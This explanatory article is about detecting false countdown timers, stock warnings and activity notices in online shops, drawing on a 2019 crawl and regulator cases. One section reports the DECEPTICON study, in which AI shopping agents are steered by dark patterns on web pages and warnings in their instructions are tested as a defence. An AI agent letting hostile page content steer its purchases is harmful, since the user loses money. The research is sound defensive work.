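# Detecting false urgency and scarcity claims by checking them against observed state

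## Urgency and scarcity messages in online shops

Online shops often put short messages next to a product to tell visitors that an offer is about to end, that stock is running low, or that other people are buying. Some of these messages have no factual basis. Researchers and consumer regulators have developed ways to identify them, mostly by comparing the message with something they can observe. AI systems raise the same question of whether a statement matches the state it describes, for instance when one reports that it has finished a task.

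An invented product page for a mattress shows three messages. Under the price, a clock counts down beside the words "Hurry! Your order is reserved for 09:58 minutes". A label on the photograph reads "Almost sold out", and a pop-up in the corner reads "14 people are looking at this product right now". Apart from the numbers, the wording of all three messages comes from real shops' websites, as quoted in *Three Online Retailers Caught Using False Urgency Tactics and Misleading Claims* (2026), a press release from CCS, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator.

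A visitor can check the clock fairly easily by letting it run out and then trying to order. The stock label is harder to check because the visitor cannot see the warehouse. Finding the label still there a day later would settle little, since perhaps nobody bought a mattress or the shop restocked. An ordinary shopper has almost no way to check the viewer count, because the other fourteen people, if they exist, are invisible, and the number may change before anyone could count them. Someone who reads the code behind the page might be able to check it. At the real shops, CCS found that the timer had no effect on anyone's ability to buy, that the retailer applied its scarcity labels at random, and that the viewer counts were random numbers.

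### The terms

Such messages are a type of dark pattern, an interface design that steers, pressures or deceives users into choices that benefit the service. Harry Brignull, who collected examples from shopping and travel sites, coined the term in 2010. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), the founding large-scale study of the subject, uses a definition close to the one given here. The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* defines the term similarly but emphasises that the resulting choices are often not in the consumer's best interests. Under both definitions, a design that steers users can be a dark pattern even if it doesn't lie to them.

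An urgency claim is a message that time to act is short, such as a countdown timer beside a discount. A scarcity claim is a message that little of a product is left or that demand for it is high. An activity notice, called an "activity notification" in some papers, describes other shoppers viewing a product, buying it, or putting it in their carts. Different kinds of message can appear on the same page or even in the same line. For example, Mathur and colleagues reproduce a notice from jcpenney.com that gave both the number of people who had viewed a product in the past 24 hours and the quantity left in stock.

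Timers and stock warnings draw on scarcity bias, the tendency to value scarce things more. Activity notices draw on the bandwagon effect, the tendency to value something more because others seem to value it. *Being Informed or Getting the Product?*, a paper on scarcity cues and customer reviews, cites several studies in which scarcity cues on online platforms made products seem more valuable, strengthened people's intention to buy and increased impulse purchases.

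### How a page reaches the visitor

When someone opens a product page, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, which sends back a response. On most large sites, the server builds the page after it receives the request. *Introduction to the server side*, on Mozilla's developer reference site MDN, explains that a program on the server, called server-side code, reads the product's details from a database, inserts them into a template, and sends the result to the browser. The response usually also includes JavaScript programs, called client-side code, which the browser runs. In these tests, a page load means the request, the response, and any changes the client-side code then makes to the page.

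The distinction between client-side and server-side code matters because anyone can read the first in an ordinary browser, while the second stays on the company's machines. If a script in the browser made up the number 14 in the viewer box, a patient reader can find the line that did so. If the server sent the number, an outsider can see it arrive but can't tell whether the shop counted its visitors or generated the number at random.

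A shop can also use cookies to recognise a visitor. By default, web servers do not link separate requests from the same visitor. A cookie is a small piece of data that the server sends to the browser and the browser returns with later requests. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* gives signing in as the standard case, where the server looks up an identifying number in the cookie and returns a personalised page. A session is one visitor's continuous use of a site, which the site recognises through cookies or other stored data. Sites can also keep data in the browser's own storage, where client-side scripts can read it without contacting the server.

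Cookies can affect what a tester sees. Suppose a shop starts a ten-minute clock at the first visit and stores the starting time in a cookie. If the same browser returns after four minutes, it will show six minutes left, as it would with a real deadline. A browser without the cookie will show a fresh ten minutes. A tester therefore needs to know whether their browser still has the cookie. Closing and reopening the browser may not remove it. A session cookie is supposed to vanish when the session ends, but MDN notes that some browsers restore the old session when they restart, so the cookie can last indefinitely.

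The remaining tool is the HAR (HTTP Archive) file, a log in which browsers and testing software can save their whole exchange with a site. It lists each request and response and can include the full content of the responses. A screenshot preserves what the message looked like, while a HAR file lets a checker search the received content for the message's text to find out which server sent it, or that none did.

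### The 2019 crawl

Before 2019, catalogues of dark patterns came from anecdotes and examples that users had sent in. These helped researchers name the patterns but couldn't be used to measure how common they were. Mathur and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago set out to count them.

The researchers started from a list of 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial classification service to identify 46,569 shops, and kept the 19,455 that were in English. A crawler, which is a program that operates a browser automatically, then searched each shop for up to five product pages. It found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 sites. On each page, a second crawler tried to choose a size and colour, add the product to the cart, view the cart and proceed to checkout, stopping before payment. It saved the page source, a screenshot each time the page changed, and HAR files. In a trial on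 100 product pages, this crawler reached the checkout on 66, so the record of carts and checkouts is less complete than the record of product pages.

The team analysed the text on each page. Their software split pages into segments, which are small visible blocks containing words, and also captured blocks that appeared only briefly, as a timer or pop-up might. This gave about 13 million segments. The team then replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 12 left" became the same text, and removed duplicates, which left about 1.3 million segments.

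A clustering algorithm then sorted the segments by shared words into 10,277 groups. This put similar messages together so that a person could skim them, but did not identify which were dark patterns. One researcher reviewed the groups and kept 1,768 that might be of interest. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 200 of these, looking at the screenshots and visiting the sites, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. (Kappa measures agreement between two people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.) The team discussed the disagreements, and one researcher coded the remaining groups.

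The outcome was 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the shops. The team sorted them into 15 types, and five of those types are urgency claims, scarcity claims or activity notices:

| Type of message | Instances | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 |
| "Limited time" message with no stated deadline | 88 | 84 |
| Low-stock message | 632 | 581 |
| High-demand message | 47 | 43 |
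| Activity notice | 313 | 264 |

Together these come to 1,473, about four-fifths of everything the study found. The other ten types, including hard-to-cancel subscriptions, account for the remaining 345. Nearly half of those (169) are buttons that shame people for declining an offer. The split is partly due to the study's method, which searched for patterns only in the text of product, cart and checkout pages.

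These prevalence figures are old. The list of shops dates from August 2018, and the team noted that 11.1% was a lower bound even then. Later counts are much higher. OECD's *Dark patterns are on the rise* (2024) reports a review by an international network of consumer authorities in which over 76% of the websites examined used at least one dark pattern. The difference between the two figures does not measure growth over time, because the reviewers chose different sites and classified dark patterns differently.

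The European Commission (2026) reports that 18% of traders in a recent check used pressure-selling techniques, such as countdown timers or claims that a product was running out, and that more than half of those cases were misleading. The check covered 314 online traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales, according to SCL's *European Commission and consumer authority investigate Black Friday discounts* (2026), so the figures describe shops during a peak sales period. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Its stated aims include tackling practices related to dark patterns.

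### Finding a pattern and testing its truth

The Commission's figure has two parts, how many traders used such messages and how many of the messages were misleading, and the 2019 study has the same two parts. Everything up to the total of 1,818 was a search for patterns. A countdown timer went into the count because it was a countdown timer, whether or not the offer really ended. The question of deception came afterwards, as a separate stage with separate methods. (The code that Mathur and colleagues released keeps the clustering and the long-term analysis of deception as distinct pieces.)

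The second stage was necessary because a fake timer and an honest one can have identical text. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), a paper on detecting dark patterns automatically, gives the example of bumpboxes.com, which offered a 50% discount beside a six-minute countdown. The clock restarted from six minutes on a return visit, so the discount had no deadline. But a shop whose discount did end after six minutes could use the same words and the same clock. Neither an expert nor software could tell the two apart by reading the text, because they differ only in what happens when the time runs out. An honest timer may show how long a customer has left to order and still qualify for free shipping, and Mathur and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether that should count as a dark pattern.

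The first stage replaced the number in messages such as "Only 3 left" with a placeholder. It did so without losing anything, because a low-stock message is recognisable without the number. However, the number is the part of the message that is easiest to check against actual stock.

In the second stage, the team took the sites whose messages had changing values and crawled them again every four hours for five days. They checked whether offers outlasted their timers, how stock figures were produced, and what the code behind activity notices did. They found 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites.

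The team had evidence of deception in 234 of the 1,818 cases (13%), but the other 1,584 were not necessarily honest. They include true messages, messages that were false in ways an outsider could not show, and patterns such as hard-to-cancel subscriptions, which had no timer or stock figure to test. The team also counted activity notices from the shop's server here by default, because it had little insight into how the server produced them.

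Later writing sometimes merges the two stages. *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) lists "False Urgency" among the 2019 crawl's dominant categories and describes it as timers that reset when the page reloads. The crawl's own category is "Urgency", and its 393 timers include every one the team found, whether or not it resets, so the new label makes a count of all timers look like a count of false ones.

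## What a message claims and what would show it to be false

The digits on a countdown clock can't be false by themselves, so testing the clock requires someone to state what the shop is telling its visitors. Regulators do this when they go to court. The Australian online retailer Kogan advertised a code for 10% off, and some of its emails added "48 hours left!" or "Ends midnight". In the Federal Court case *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Kogan Australia Pty Ltd* (2020), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) restated the adverts as a claim that buyers who used the code would get 10% off the price at which the products were on sale for a reasonable period. The quoted adverts don't mention such a period, but the claim needs one to establish which price the 10% is taken from.

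The truth condition of a claim is the state of affairs that must hold for it to be true. For the three commonest kinds of message, the truth conditions are roughly these:

| Message, seen at time t | What must hold for it to be true |
|---|---|
| Timer beside a discount, with r left to run | Just after t + r, the shop no longer offers the product on equal or better terms |
| "Only n left" | At t, the shop has n units to sell and no more |
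| "n people bought this today" | At least n purchases of this product took place today |

Some timers have nothing to do with discounts. Mathur and colleagues found shipping countdowns, and also cart timers such as "Your cart will expire in 10:00 minutes". A shop that shows a cart timer claims that it will hold the goods until the deadline and then release them, so checking the price after the deadline would not test the claim.

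### The timer rule

For a discount timer, the claim can take the form of a short rule:

$$p(x, s) > p(x, t) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ such that } t + r < s \le t + r + w$$

Here x is the exact product, t is the moment when the visitor saw the timer, and r is the time left on it, so t + r is the deadline. The symbol s stands for any moment in a stretch of time that starts at the deadline and lasts for a period w. The price p(x, s) is the lowest total at which the shop would sell x to this buyer at moment s, including delivery and allowing for any free gifts. In words, the price must be higher at every moment in the period after the deadline than it was when the visitor saw the clock. (If the shop stops selling x altogether, the claim counts as true, since the offer has gone.)

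Mathur and colleagues classed a countdown timer as deceptive if the same offer was still valid after the timer ran out, whether the timer then reset or stayed at zero. A timer that resets every midnight can therefore be honest if each reset brings a different offer.

The rule is slightly wider than those criteria because it also covers cases where a better offer follows. If a shop replaces 30% off with 45% off at the deadline, the "same offer" has arguably ended, but customers gained nothing by hurrying to catch it.

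### What a tester has to fix first

To apply the rule, a tester must decide what each symbol refers to. For x, an example comes from the shoe shop 6pm.com, where a visitor saw "Only 3 left in stock" after choosing the product options, so the number described one version of the shoe. If a tester later found plenty of pairs in another size, that would not have shown the message to be false.

It can also be unclear which offer a timer applies to. Mathur and colleagues show a countdown on mattressfirm.com for a "Flash Sale" in which most of the discounted products stayed the same from day to day. Each day's sale did end if it is treated as a single event, but most of the products apparently cost no more the next morning, which is what matters to a customer looking at one mattress. It seems best to treat a timer above a whole sale as a separate claim about each product in it, and some of those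 claims may be true.

The test also has to define what counts as the same deal. The law firm Marshalls & Dent & Wilmoth Lawyers, describing the ACCC's case against the mattress seller Emma Sleep, writes that its timers would reset, or that products stayed on sale at the "same or a similar discounted price". If a mattress goes from $500 to $502 at midnight, the price is similar, but the timer still counts as honest under the rule as written. A tester can avoid this by requiring the price to rise by some minimum amount, chosen in advance.

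The Emma Sleep case also shows why the rule uses the price rather than the percentage. The ACCC found that the company had never sold 58 of 74 advertised products at the crossed-out "full" price. A shop that makes up the starting price can change the advertised percentage without changing what the customer pays.

The period w is the hardest to choose because no timer shows it. If w is one minute, a shop could raise its prices at midnight, lower them two minutes later and pass the test. If w is a year, next year's January sale would refute this year's claim. Anything between a day and a few weeks seems defensible for an ordinary sale, provided the tester picks the number before looking at the results. Many real cases fail at any value of w because the discount never ends.

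Activity notices have a time window too, but it is in the past. The clothing retailer tkmaxx.com made a definite claim when it told visitors how many people had added a product to their carts in the last 72 hours. Mathur and colleagues also give the example "90 people have viewed this product", which has no window and might count every view since the product was listed. A word like "just" can also set a window. 6pm.com showed a pop-up saying "You just missed it" for every sold-out product, even when the product had been out of stock for days. In those cases the product was unavailable, but it had not just sold out.

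The ACCC is unlikely to accept a shop settling these choices in its small print, for example by reserving a right to extend any sale. Kelly (2026), in *ACCC targets Black Friday emails, socials*, reports that the ACCC warned retailers not to use fine print to qualify the headline message of a promotion.

### What one observation can settle

Suppose a tester returns to the same product in the same browser ten minutes after the deadline and finds the old price. The rule covers every moment in the period, so this one visit refutes the claim.

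If the price has gone up, the tester knows only that the discount was unavailable to them at that moment. It could return an hour later, or the shop could still be offering it to other people. Twenty more visits would make the claim more believable, but a crawler that visits every four hours can miss a discount that comes back for two. So a tester who finds the discount still on offer can report that the timer was false, but one who never finds it can report only that no visit showed the timer to be false. Testing some of a shop's timers also can't establish that all of them are genuine, since ten genuine deadlines don't guarantee that the eleventh will be.

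A second visit can show that a message was false only if the tester compares the same product on the same terms. The comparison is invalid if the second visit was for a different colour, or if a coupon left over from an earlier session lowered the price.

Stock claims are hard to check later because they describe a single moment. If a page shows "Only 3 left" at noon and "Only 5 left" at four o'clock, the shop may have received a delivery in between. An order for four units, placed at noon and shipped immediately, would be much stronger evidence that the noon message was false.

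"n people bought this today" means that *at least* n purchases were made today, so finding n of them would prove it. To refute it, a checker would need the complete list of the day's orders or some other way of knowing that the number did not come from those orders, and an ordinary visitor has neither.

### Facts, forecasts and plans

"Only 3 left" is a statement about current stock, so it is either true or false when the visitor reads it. "Likely to sell out" is a forecast of what other customers will do, which may turn out wrong even if the shop had good reason to make it.

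A sale deadline is a claim about the future, and the shop itself decides whether it comes true. A customer who reads "ends Sunday" will therefore believe that the discount will be gone on Monday and that the shop currently plans to end it on Sunday. Anyone can test the first belief by returning on Monday. The second is about the shop's current plan, and the evidence for it is in the shop's emails and calendars.

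A shop's prediction about when a sale will end can be false even if the shop stated its plans truthfully, and it can be true even if the shop misstated them. A shop might plan to end a sale on Sunday, sell little over the weekend and extend the sale on Monday morning. Its prediction was false, but it did not misstate its plans. Another shop might plan all along to extend the sale but sell out on Sunday night, so the deadline it announced turns out to be correct by luck.

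*ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400* (Rijo, 2026) describes two Australian cases from September 2026 that show the difference. Both came out of the ACCC's November 2025 sweep of Black Friday advertising. The ACCC said around half of the 50 retailers it reviewed made concerning claims.

James Lane, a furniture chain, advertised that its Black Friday sale would end on 3 December 2025. On that day its homepage displayed "Sale ends today!", but the discounted prices continued for another week. A shopper who returned on 4 December could have shown that the deadline was false, but could not have known whether James Lane had changed its mind overnight. The ACCC found that the company had decided before the sale began to run the discount past the advertised date. On the ACCC's account, the claim about the company's plans was therefore already false when James Lane first published it. James Lane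 paid a penalty of A$19,800.

In early November 2025, Vuly, which sells trampolines and other play equipment, advertised "up to 30% off" in a sale called Click Frenzy, with the line "Hurry offer ends midnight 14th Nov" and a countdown timer. The timer read 3 days, 8 hours, 45 minutes and 39 seconds in the ACCC's screenshot. "Midnight 14th Nov" could mean either end of the 14th, and adding the time left on the timer to the time of the screenshot would show which. As soon as the timer ran out, the discount rose to "up to 45% off" in a new sale, and the timer showed a new end date. Later that month, the timer for Vuly's Black Friday sale reached zero, but the discount continued and the timer reset again. Vuly paid A$39,600 under two notices.

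Under the timer rule, it wouldn't help Vuly to say that Click Frenzy ended on time and a different sale followed. That would be literally correct, but the rule concerns the price, not the name of the sale. The phrase "up to" makes the case weaker, because a rise in the maximum discount from 30% to 45% does not prove that any particular trampoline got cheaper. Strictly, a tester would want the price of one product before and after.

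Rijo reports no finding about when Vuly decided to continue its discounts. The speed of the first changeover and the repetition within a month suggest preparation, but this is an inference, and much weaker evidence than the ACCC had against James Lane. The ACCC does not seem to have needed stronger evidence of planning, because its stated ground concerned what happened to the offer. The same or a higher discount continued with a new timer after the sale period had ended.

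Both cases remain allegations. The ACCC can issue an infringement notice when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a business broke the law, and a business that pays does not thereby admit anything, as ICPEN's *Michael Hill, MyHouse, and Hairhouse Online pay penalties* explains in connection with three earlier penalties. (ICPEN is an international network of consumer protection authorities.)

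### "Ends soon" and "selling fast"

Some messages contain very little that a tester can check. Mathur and colleagues found 88 limited-time messages with no deadline, including one on the fashion site chicwish.com for a sale that would end "soon". They checked that each shop had not disclosed a deadline elsewhere, such as in the fine print or the terms of sale. They classified these messages as hiding information rather than as deceptive, which seems right because the messages gave no date that could be false.

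The claim that a sale is "ending soon" would be false if the sale ran for another two years. But "soon" has no agreed cut-off, so on any given day the shop can reply that the end is still coming. A tester can make the claim testable by fixing a limit beforehand, say 60 days, although the shop can dispute that limit.

A long enough record makes that dispute hard to win. ACCC's *Bedding supplier Emma Sleep to pay a total of $15m in penalties* describes conduct from June 2020 to March 2023 that included a timer that reset itself and false claims suggesting the sale was ending soon. The Federal Court made findings in this case, unlike in the James Lane and Vuly matters.

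Messages about demand are vaguer still. Of the 47 high-demand messages in the 2019 crawl, 38 appeared regardless of the product or what was in the cart. On fashionnova.com, for example, the cart page showed a message that the customer's items were selling out quickly, whatever the items were. Whether those 38 messages are false depends on what "in high demand" means. It can't be true of every product if it means that a product sells faster than the shop's other products, but a successful shop might be able to say it about everything if it only means that the product sells well.

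If a message appears beside every product, a customer learns nothing about a particular product from seeing it there. The message is probably an ungrounded claim, meaning that the process that generates it doesn't use the state it describes, so it is true only by accident. This is less certain for any single shop, because the crawler visited at most five of its product pages.

Stock messages are similarly hard to disprove when they leave out the number. Of the 632 low-stock messages, 49 gave no quantity. The shoe shop orthofeet.com put "Hurry, limited quantities left!" on nearly all its products, a claim that is hard to disprove because every stock of shoes is limited.

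### Avoiding the pattern instead of checking it

Checking takes time, and a customer who needs flowers today can't wait until midnight to see whether the discount ends. The customer could instead treat every urgency claim as a warning sign and buy something else. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested a rule of this kind on AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks.

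The researchers built 600 shopping, booking and similar tasks on invented websites, each with a dark pattern, and added 100 on archived copies of real sites. They measured how often agents did what the pattern pushed them to do. On the invented sites, four agents, built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, did so in 74.7% of attempts on average, compared with 31% for human participants.

One task was to buy the best air fryer. A pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" because it would soon be "Gone Forever". This message also gave no date to check. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed it as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With a much larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought Air Fryer B.

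Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences. Adding general descriptions of dark patterns to the agents' instructions lowered the average from 74.7% to 62.7%. They also tried warning the agent about the particular kind of pattern on the page and advising it on what to do. For urgency, the advice was to "pick any other item that is not subject to the pattern". This second defence lowered the average across all kinds of pattern to 46.1%. The improvement was largest for urgency, where the rate fell to less than a fifth of its original level.

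The researchers obtained these figures by always supplying the correct warning, as a perfect detector would. When they tested the models as detectors, the models spotted the pattern at least once in only 63% to 73% of tasks, so the benefit would presumably be smaller in ordinary use.

The larger problem is that the experiment includes no genuine timers. Cuvin and colleagues removed the pattern altogether from the comparison pages, so an agent never saw a discount that really did end at midnight. They also designed the tasks so that following the pattern was always against the user's interests. Ignoring a timer therefore never harmed the user, and the results can't show how much harm it would do under other conditions.

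If a shopping agent avoids every product with a timer, a seller with a real deadline loses the sale just as a seller with a fake one does, and the user misses a real discount. If many customers used such agents, shops would have a reason to remove their timers but no reason to make them accurate. A shop could even put a timer beside its cheapest product to steer agents towards a more expensive one.

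An advantage of the rule is that an agent can apply it before the purchase, when it cannot yet check the later price. Cuvin and colleagues warned the agents about timers on offers that "often remain valid even after the timer expires". If that is true of most timers an agent meets, avoiding all offers with timers might be reasonable for the buyer. But the rule does not test whether a particular timer is accurate, so it also excludes offers from honest sellers.

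A gentler instruction would be to ignore the clock and judge the product on its price and quality. An honest seller would then lose only the extra push from the timer, and the trick with the cheapest product would stop working. The researchers' warning about activity notices included similar advice as well as the instruction to choose another item, but their urgency warning left out the similar advice. They did not test the two instructions separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from avoiding the product.

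## Testing countdown timers by returning after the deadline

Checking the countdown timer on one mattress offer after its deadline takes little more than a phone reminder. Mathur and colleagues had 393 timers to check, so they used the crawler from their main study to revisit the pages.

### The 2019 procedure

The procedure went like this:

1. The crawler visited each site once every four hours for five days and took screenshots.
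2. For each timer, the researchers stitched the screenshots from successive visits into a video.
3. They watched the video to see how the timer behaved.
4. They classed the timer as deceptive if the same offer outlasted it.

The team found 157 deceptive timers on 140 sites, or 40% of the timers and 39% of the 361 sites that had one. These timers made up two-thirds of all the deceptive messages the study found. One was on the fashion site justfab.com, where a "Member Exclusive" offer appeared with a 60-minute countdown but was still valid after the countdown ended.

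Software could have spotted a clock jumping from zero back to 24 hours, but judging whether the offer is the same is harder to automate. A shop might replace "Flash Sale, 30% off" with "Weekend Event, 30% off", and software that compares the wording could miss that the discount hasn't changed. Conversely, a shipping countdown can restart every afternoon beside identical words and still be honest, because an order placed after the cut-off arrives a day later. A person watching the video can recognise both cases.

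A screenshot of a banner shows only that the shop is still advertising the offer. If the shop raised its prices on time but forgot to take the banner down, someone looking at the screenshot could mistake a real deadline for a false one. A tester can guard against this by recording the cart total on every visit, including delivery and any discount code.

### What thirty visits can show

One visit every four hours for five days makes 30 visits spanning 116 hours. How much they reveal depends mostly on how much time is left on the timer.

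A crawler might first see a 60-minute timer, like the one on justfab.com, at noon with the full hour left, and return at four o'clock, three hours after the deadline. If the shop still offers the noon price, the timer was false. The crawler doesn't need to see the timer reach zero. It would miss a price rise that lasted only from one o'clock until three, but a shop that lowers its price again after two hours has not really ended the offer.

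Evenly spaced visits can make a short timer look frozen in the video. Suppose a shop's clock restarts every hour, on the hour, for everyone. A crawler that visits at 12:20, 16:20 and 20:20 would record 40 minutes left each time, because four hours is a whole number of cycles. A clock that starts at 60 minutes for each new visitor would also seem frozen, at 60. Real visits would drift by a few minutes, which helps, but varying the times on purpose would be safer.

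The schedule suits a daily timer best. If the timer expires at midnight, the 30 visits span four or five deadlines, and the crawler always returns within four hours of each one. The tester can therefore repeat the same test on the shop several times.

This schedule can't test a timer with six days left, because all 30 visits come before the deadline and can't show that the offer outlasts the timer. It works only slightly better for a timer with four and a half days left. The last visit comes eight hours after the deadline, so the crawler would miss a discount that the shop brought back the next morning.

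The 236 timers that the team did not class as deceptive include both honest timers and timers whose deadlines came too late to test. The true number of false timers was probably higher than 157, although a few of the 157 may have been stale banners or honest extensions.

A tester with only a few timers to check can get better results from fewer visits by planning them around the time left on each timer. For a 60-minute timer, that could mean returning after 61 minutes, the next day and a week later. For a timer with six days left, the first useful return is on the seventh day. The fixed schedule is easier to run on hundreds of sites at once, and it also shows whether a timer changes erratically before it reaches zero.

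### Timers that start afresh for each visitor

Some countdown timers start when the visitor arrives and use a cookie to track the time, so the result of a return visit depends on which browser the tester uses.

Suppose one person opens a shop's page at noon and sees "the sale ends in 60:00", and another opens it at 12:45 and sees the same message. The first timer puts the end of the sale at 1:00 and the second puts it at 1:45, so at least one of them is wrong. But if the message was "your welcome discount ends in 60:00", both could be right, because each visitor may have a separate discount.

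To tell such cases apart, a tester needs to check the page before and after the deadline, each time in both the original session and a fresh one. The tester opens the page in a clean browser and notes the price and the time left. A few minutes later, they reload that page and also open it in a second clean browser. After the deadline, they reload the original page again and open it in a third clean browser, because the second now has its own cookie. For a cart timer, the tester also adds the product to the cart in each browser.

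| Visit | What the tester finds | Sale deadline | Cart reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, before expiry | The clock has kept counting down | Fits a real deadline | Fits a real reservation |
| Same session, before expiry | The clock has restarted | One buyer has seen two end times, so at least one is false | The reservation has no fixed end |
| Fresh session, before expiry | The clock shows the same time left as the original | Fits one deadline for everyone | Suspicious, since the carts were filled at different times |
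| Fresh session, before expiry | The clock starts from the top | At least one end time is false, unless each visitor has a personal offer | Normal |
| Same session, after expiry | The old price, or the full cart, is still there | False | Proves little, since the shop may have released goods that nobody else bought |
| Same session, after expiry | The price is higher, or the cart is empty | Not refuted for this visitor | Fits a real reservation |
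| Fresh session, after expiry | The product is available at the old price | The sale has not ended, though a personal offer may have | Normal, since the shop should have released the goods |
| Fresh session, after expiry | The price is higher, or the product is unavailable | Not refuted | Someone may have bought it, or the shop may not have released it |

Visits before expiry can expose a false sale deadline within minutes. If two clocks show different end times for the same sale, at least one is wrong. However, the tester doesn't yet know which one, or whether the shop will ever raise the price.

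Matching countdowns are weaker evidence of a shared deadline if both browsers run on the same computer. A script can work out the time left until midnight from the computer's own clock, so the two browsers would agree even if the shop had set no common deadline. A tester can check this by running the browsers on two computers set to different time zones. If there is a single deadline, both countdowns should still show the same time left.

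Personal offers are the hardest case to judge. Suppose the price goes up in the original browser after an hour, but a clean browser gets the discount and a new 60-minute clock. The timer rule depends on the lowest price at which the shop would sell to this buyer, and someone who opens a clean browser is still the same buyer, so a strict reading makes the claim false. That seems too harsh if the shop limits the discount to one order per new customer, since the visitor gets it again only by passing as someone else. It seems fair if the shop sets no such limit and gives the discount to any browser.

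Cart reservations need a different test, because a shop can hold goods for one customer and still have plenty to sell to others. Suppose a shop has one lamp left. A tester puts it in the cart, and the page shows that the order is reserved for ten minutes. A second browser should be unable to buy the lamp until the ten minutes are over. If it can buy the lamp at minute five, the shop was not holding it. With forty lamps in stock, the second browser could buy one at any time, so the test would not show whether the shop was holding one for the tester.

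The test is therefore hard to carry out from outside. The tester has to know that only one lamp is left, and the shop's own stock message may be unreliable. They may also have to complete the purchase to be sure it would go through. The Singapore regulator found that the "reserved" timer described at the start had no effect on anyone's ability to buy, which is what such a test would look for. The claim "Your cart will expire" is easier to check, because a cart that is still full at minute eleven has not expired.

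Mathur and colleagues don't say in their description of the monitoring whether the crawler kept its cookies between visits. If it did, it could pass a shop that ended the offer for that returning visitor but still gave it to every newcomer. A crawler that deleted its cookies would be treated as a newcomer each time, so it could fail a shop whose personal offers really did lapse. Cookies make no difference to a clock that everyone shares, so the uncertainty affects only the per-visitor clocks among the 393, which the researchers didn't count separately.

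### The test in the hands of regulators

Consumer authorities have since run the same kind of test. In 2023 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) reported that an automated check of thousands of online stores aimed at Dutch consumers had found hundreds of timers. In 41 cases, the deal was still available after the timer reached zero, or a new timer started with the same or a better offer. ACM told the stores to stop.

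ACM's test is slightly stricter on shops than the 2019 criteria because, like the timer rule, it also covers better offers. ACM allows timers but requires them to have "actual consequences", meaning the deal must end when the timer reaches zero.

If "hundreds" means anything from 200 to 999, the 41 cases were between 4% and 21% of the timers, well below the 40% in the 2019 study. This doesn't show that false timers had become less common, because the two checks covered different shops, and an authority that plans to confront a business may leave out doubtful cases that a researcher would count. ACM's announcement also didn't give its visiting schedule, so readers can't tell which timers it was able to test.

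The European Commission also announced an EU sweep in 2023 that counted shops instead of timers. National authorities checked 399 online shops and found fake countdown timers at 42, about one in ten. The 2019 crawl found deceptive timers at 140 of 11,286 shops, just over 1%. The choice of shops probably explains much of this difference, since authorities checking only 399 shops can focus on the kind of retailer that uses timers.

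ACM has also applied the test to a video game, Fortnite. In 2024 it fined the game's maker, Epic Games, partly because items in the game's shop stayed on sale after their 24-hour timers ran out. The timers supposedly showed when an item would leave the shop, so a tester could check them without comparing prices.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has pursued several such cases, including one concerning Wowcher, a website that sells daily deals. According to SCL's *Wowcher to change practices and issue refunds after CMA investigation*, the CMA was particularly concerned that a large majority of the products were still available after the daily timer ended, at a price that "did not differ significantly". A shop could explain one product left at the old price as an oversight, but it could hardly explain most of its catalogue that way.

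On 17 November 2025 the CMA opened cases against two homeware retailers, Wayfair and Appliances Direct. The *Wayfair* (2025) case concerns whether the company's time-limited sales "ended when they said they would". The *Appliances Direct* (2025) case concerns the same issue, and also whether the company automatically opted customers in to buying extra services.

On 14 October 2026, Wayfair was fined £4.8 million and Appliances Direct £1.2 million. The competition lawyer Charlie Markillie explains the fines in Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026). Wayfair had advertised products in a "24-hour flash sale" that were still available at the same or a lower price after it ended. Appliances Direct had used flash sale banners suggesting that its deals were limited, but the same discount codes kept reappearing over many days.

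In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026), the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, confirms that the CMA settled both cases. Those two cases and a third, against Gold's Gym, led to over £6 million in penalties and more than £440,000 in redress for consumers. Cochrane does not describe the evidence, but Markillie's descriptions show roughly what the evidence had to establish.

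For Wayfair, the CMA needed the prices of particular products during the 24 hours and again afterwards. This matches the timer rule almost word for word, including the possibility of a lower price later. For Appliances Direct, it needed evidence from a longer period. If a code reappears over many days, a tester who returns once might find it missing and conclude that the deal had ended. Only a record of many days would show the pattern, and the tester would also want to check whether the code still worked at the checkout while the banner was gone.

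A regulator can get such a record from the retailer instead of collecting it by visiting the website. The CMA's timetable for both cases set aside November 2025 to March 2026 for gathering information and evidence, and the CMA said it would engage with each company. A price history from a retailer's systems would cover the hours between a crawler's visits. It would also avoid the problem of cookies, since it would show what the retailer charged all its customers.

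### When shops extend sales for honest reasons

Shops sometimes extend a sale for good reasons, such as slow business, a payment page that failed on the last evening, or a supplier's agreement to fund another week of discounts. A tester who returns after the deadline will see the discount still running whether the shop had such a reason or never meant to end the sale.

The deadline was false either way, but the reason matters to anyone claiming that the shop misled people on purpose. A single return visit could not have revealed the advance planning that Rijo reports at James Lane.

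Repeated extensions are better evidence. Suppose that an honest shop extends one sale in five, and that a shop with a fake deadline extends every time. (The figure of one in five is invented for the example.) Each extension then multiplies the odds that the deadlines are fake by five. In general,

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ extensions} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{k}$$

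where q is the chance that an honest shop extends a given sale, and k is the number of extensions in a row. Suppose a tester begins by thinking that one shop in ten uses fake deadlines, which is odds of 1 to 9. After one extension, the probability that this shop does so is 36%. It is 74% after two and 93% after three.

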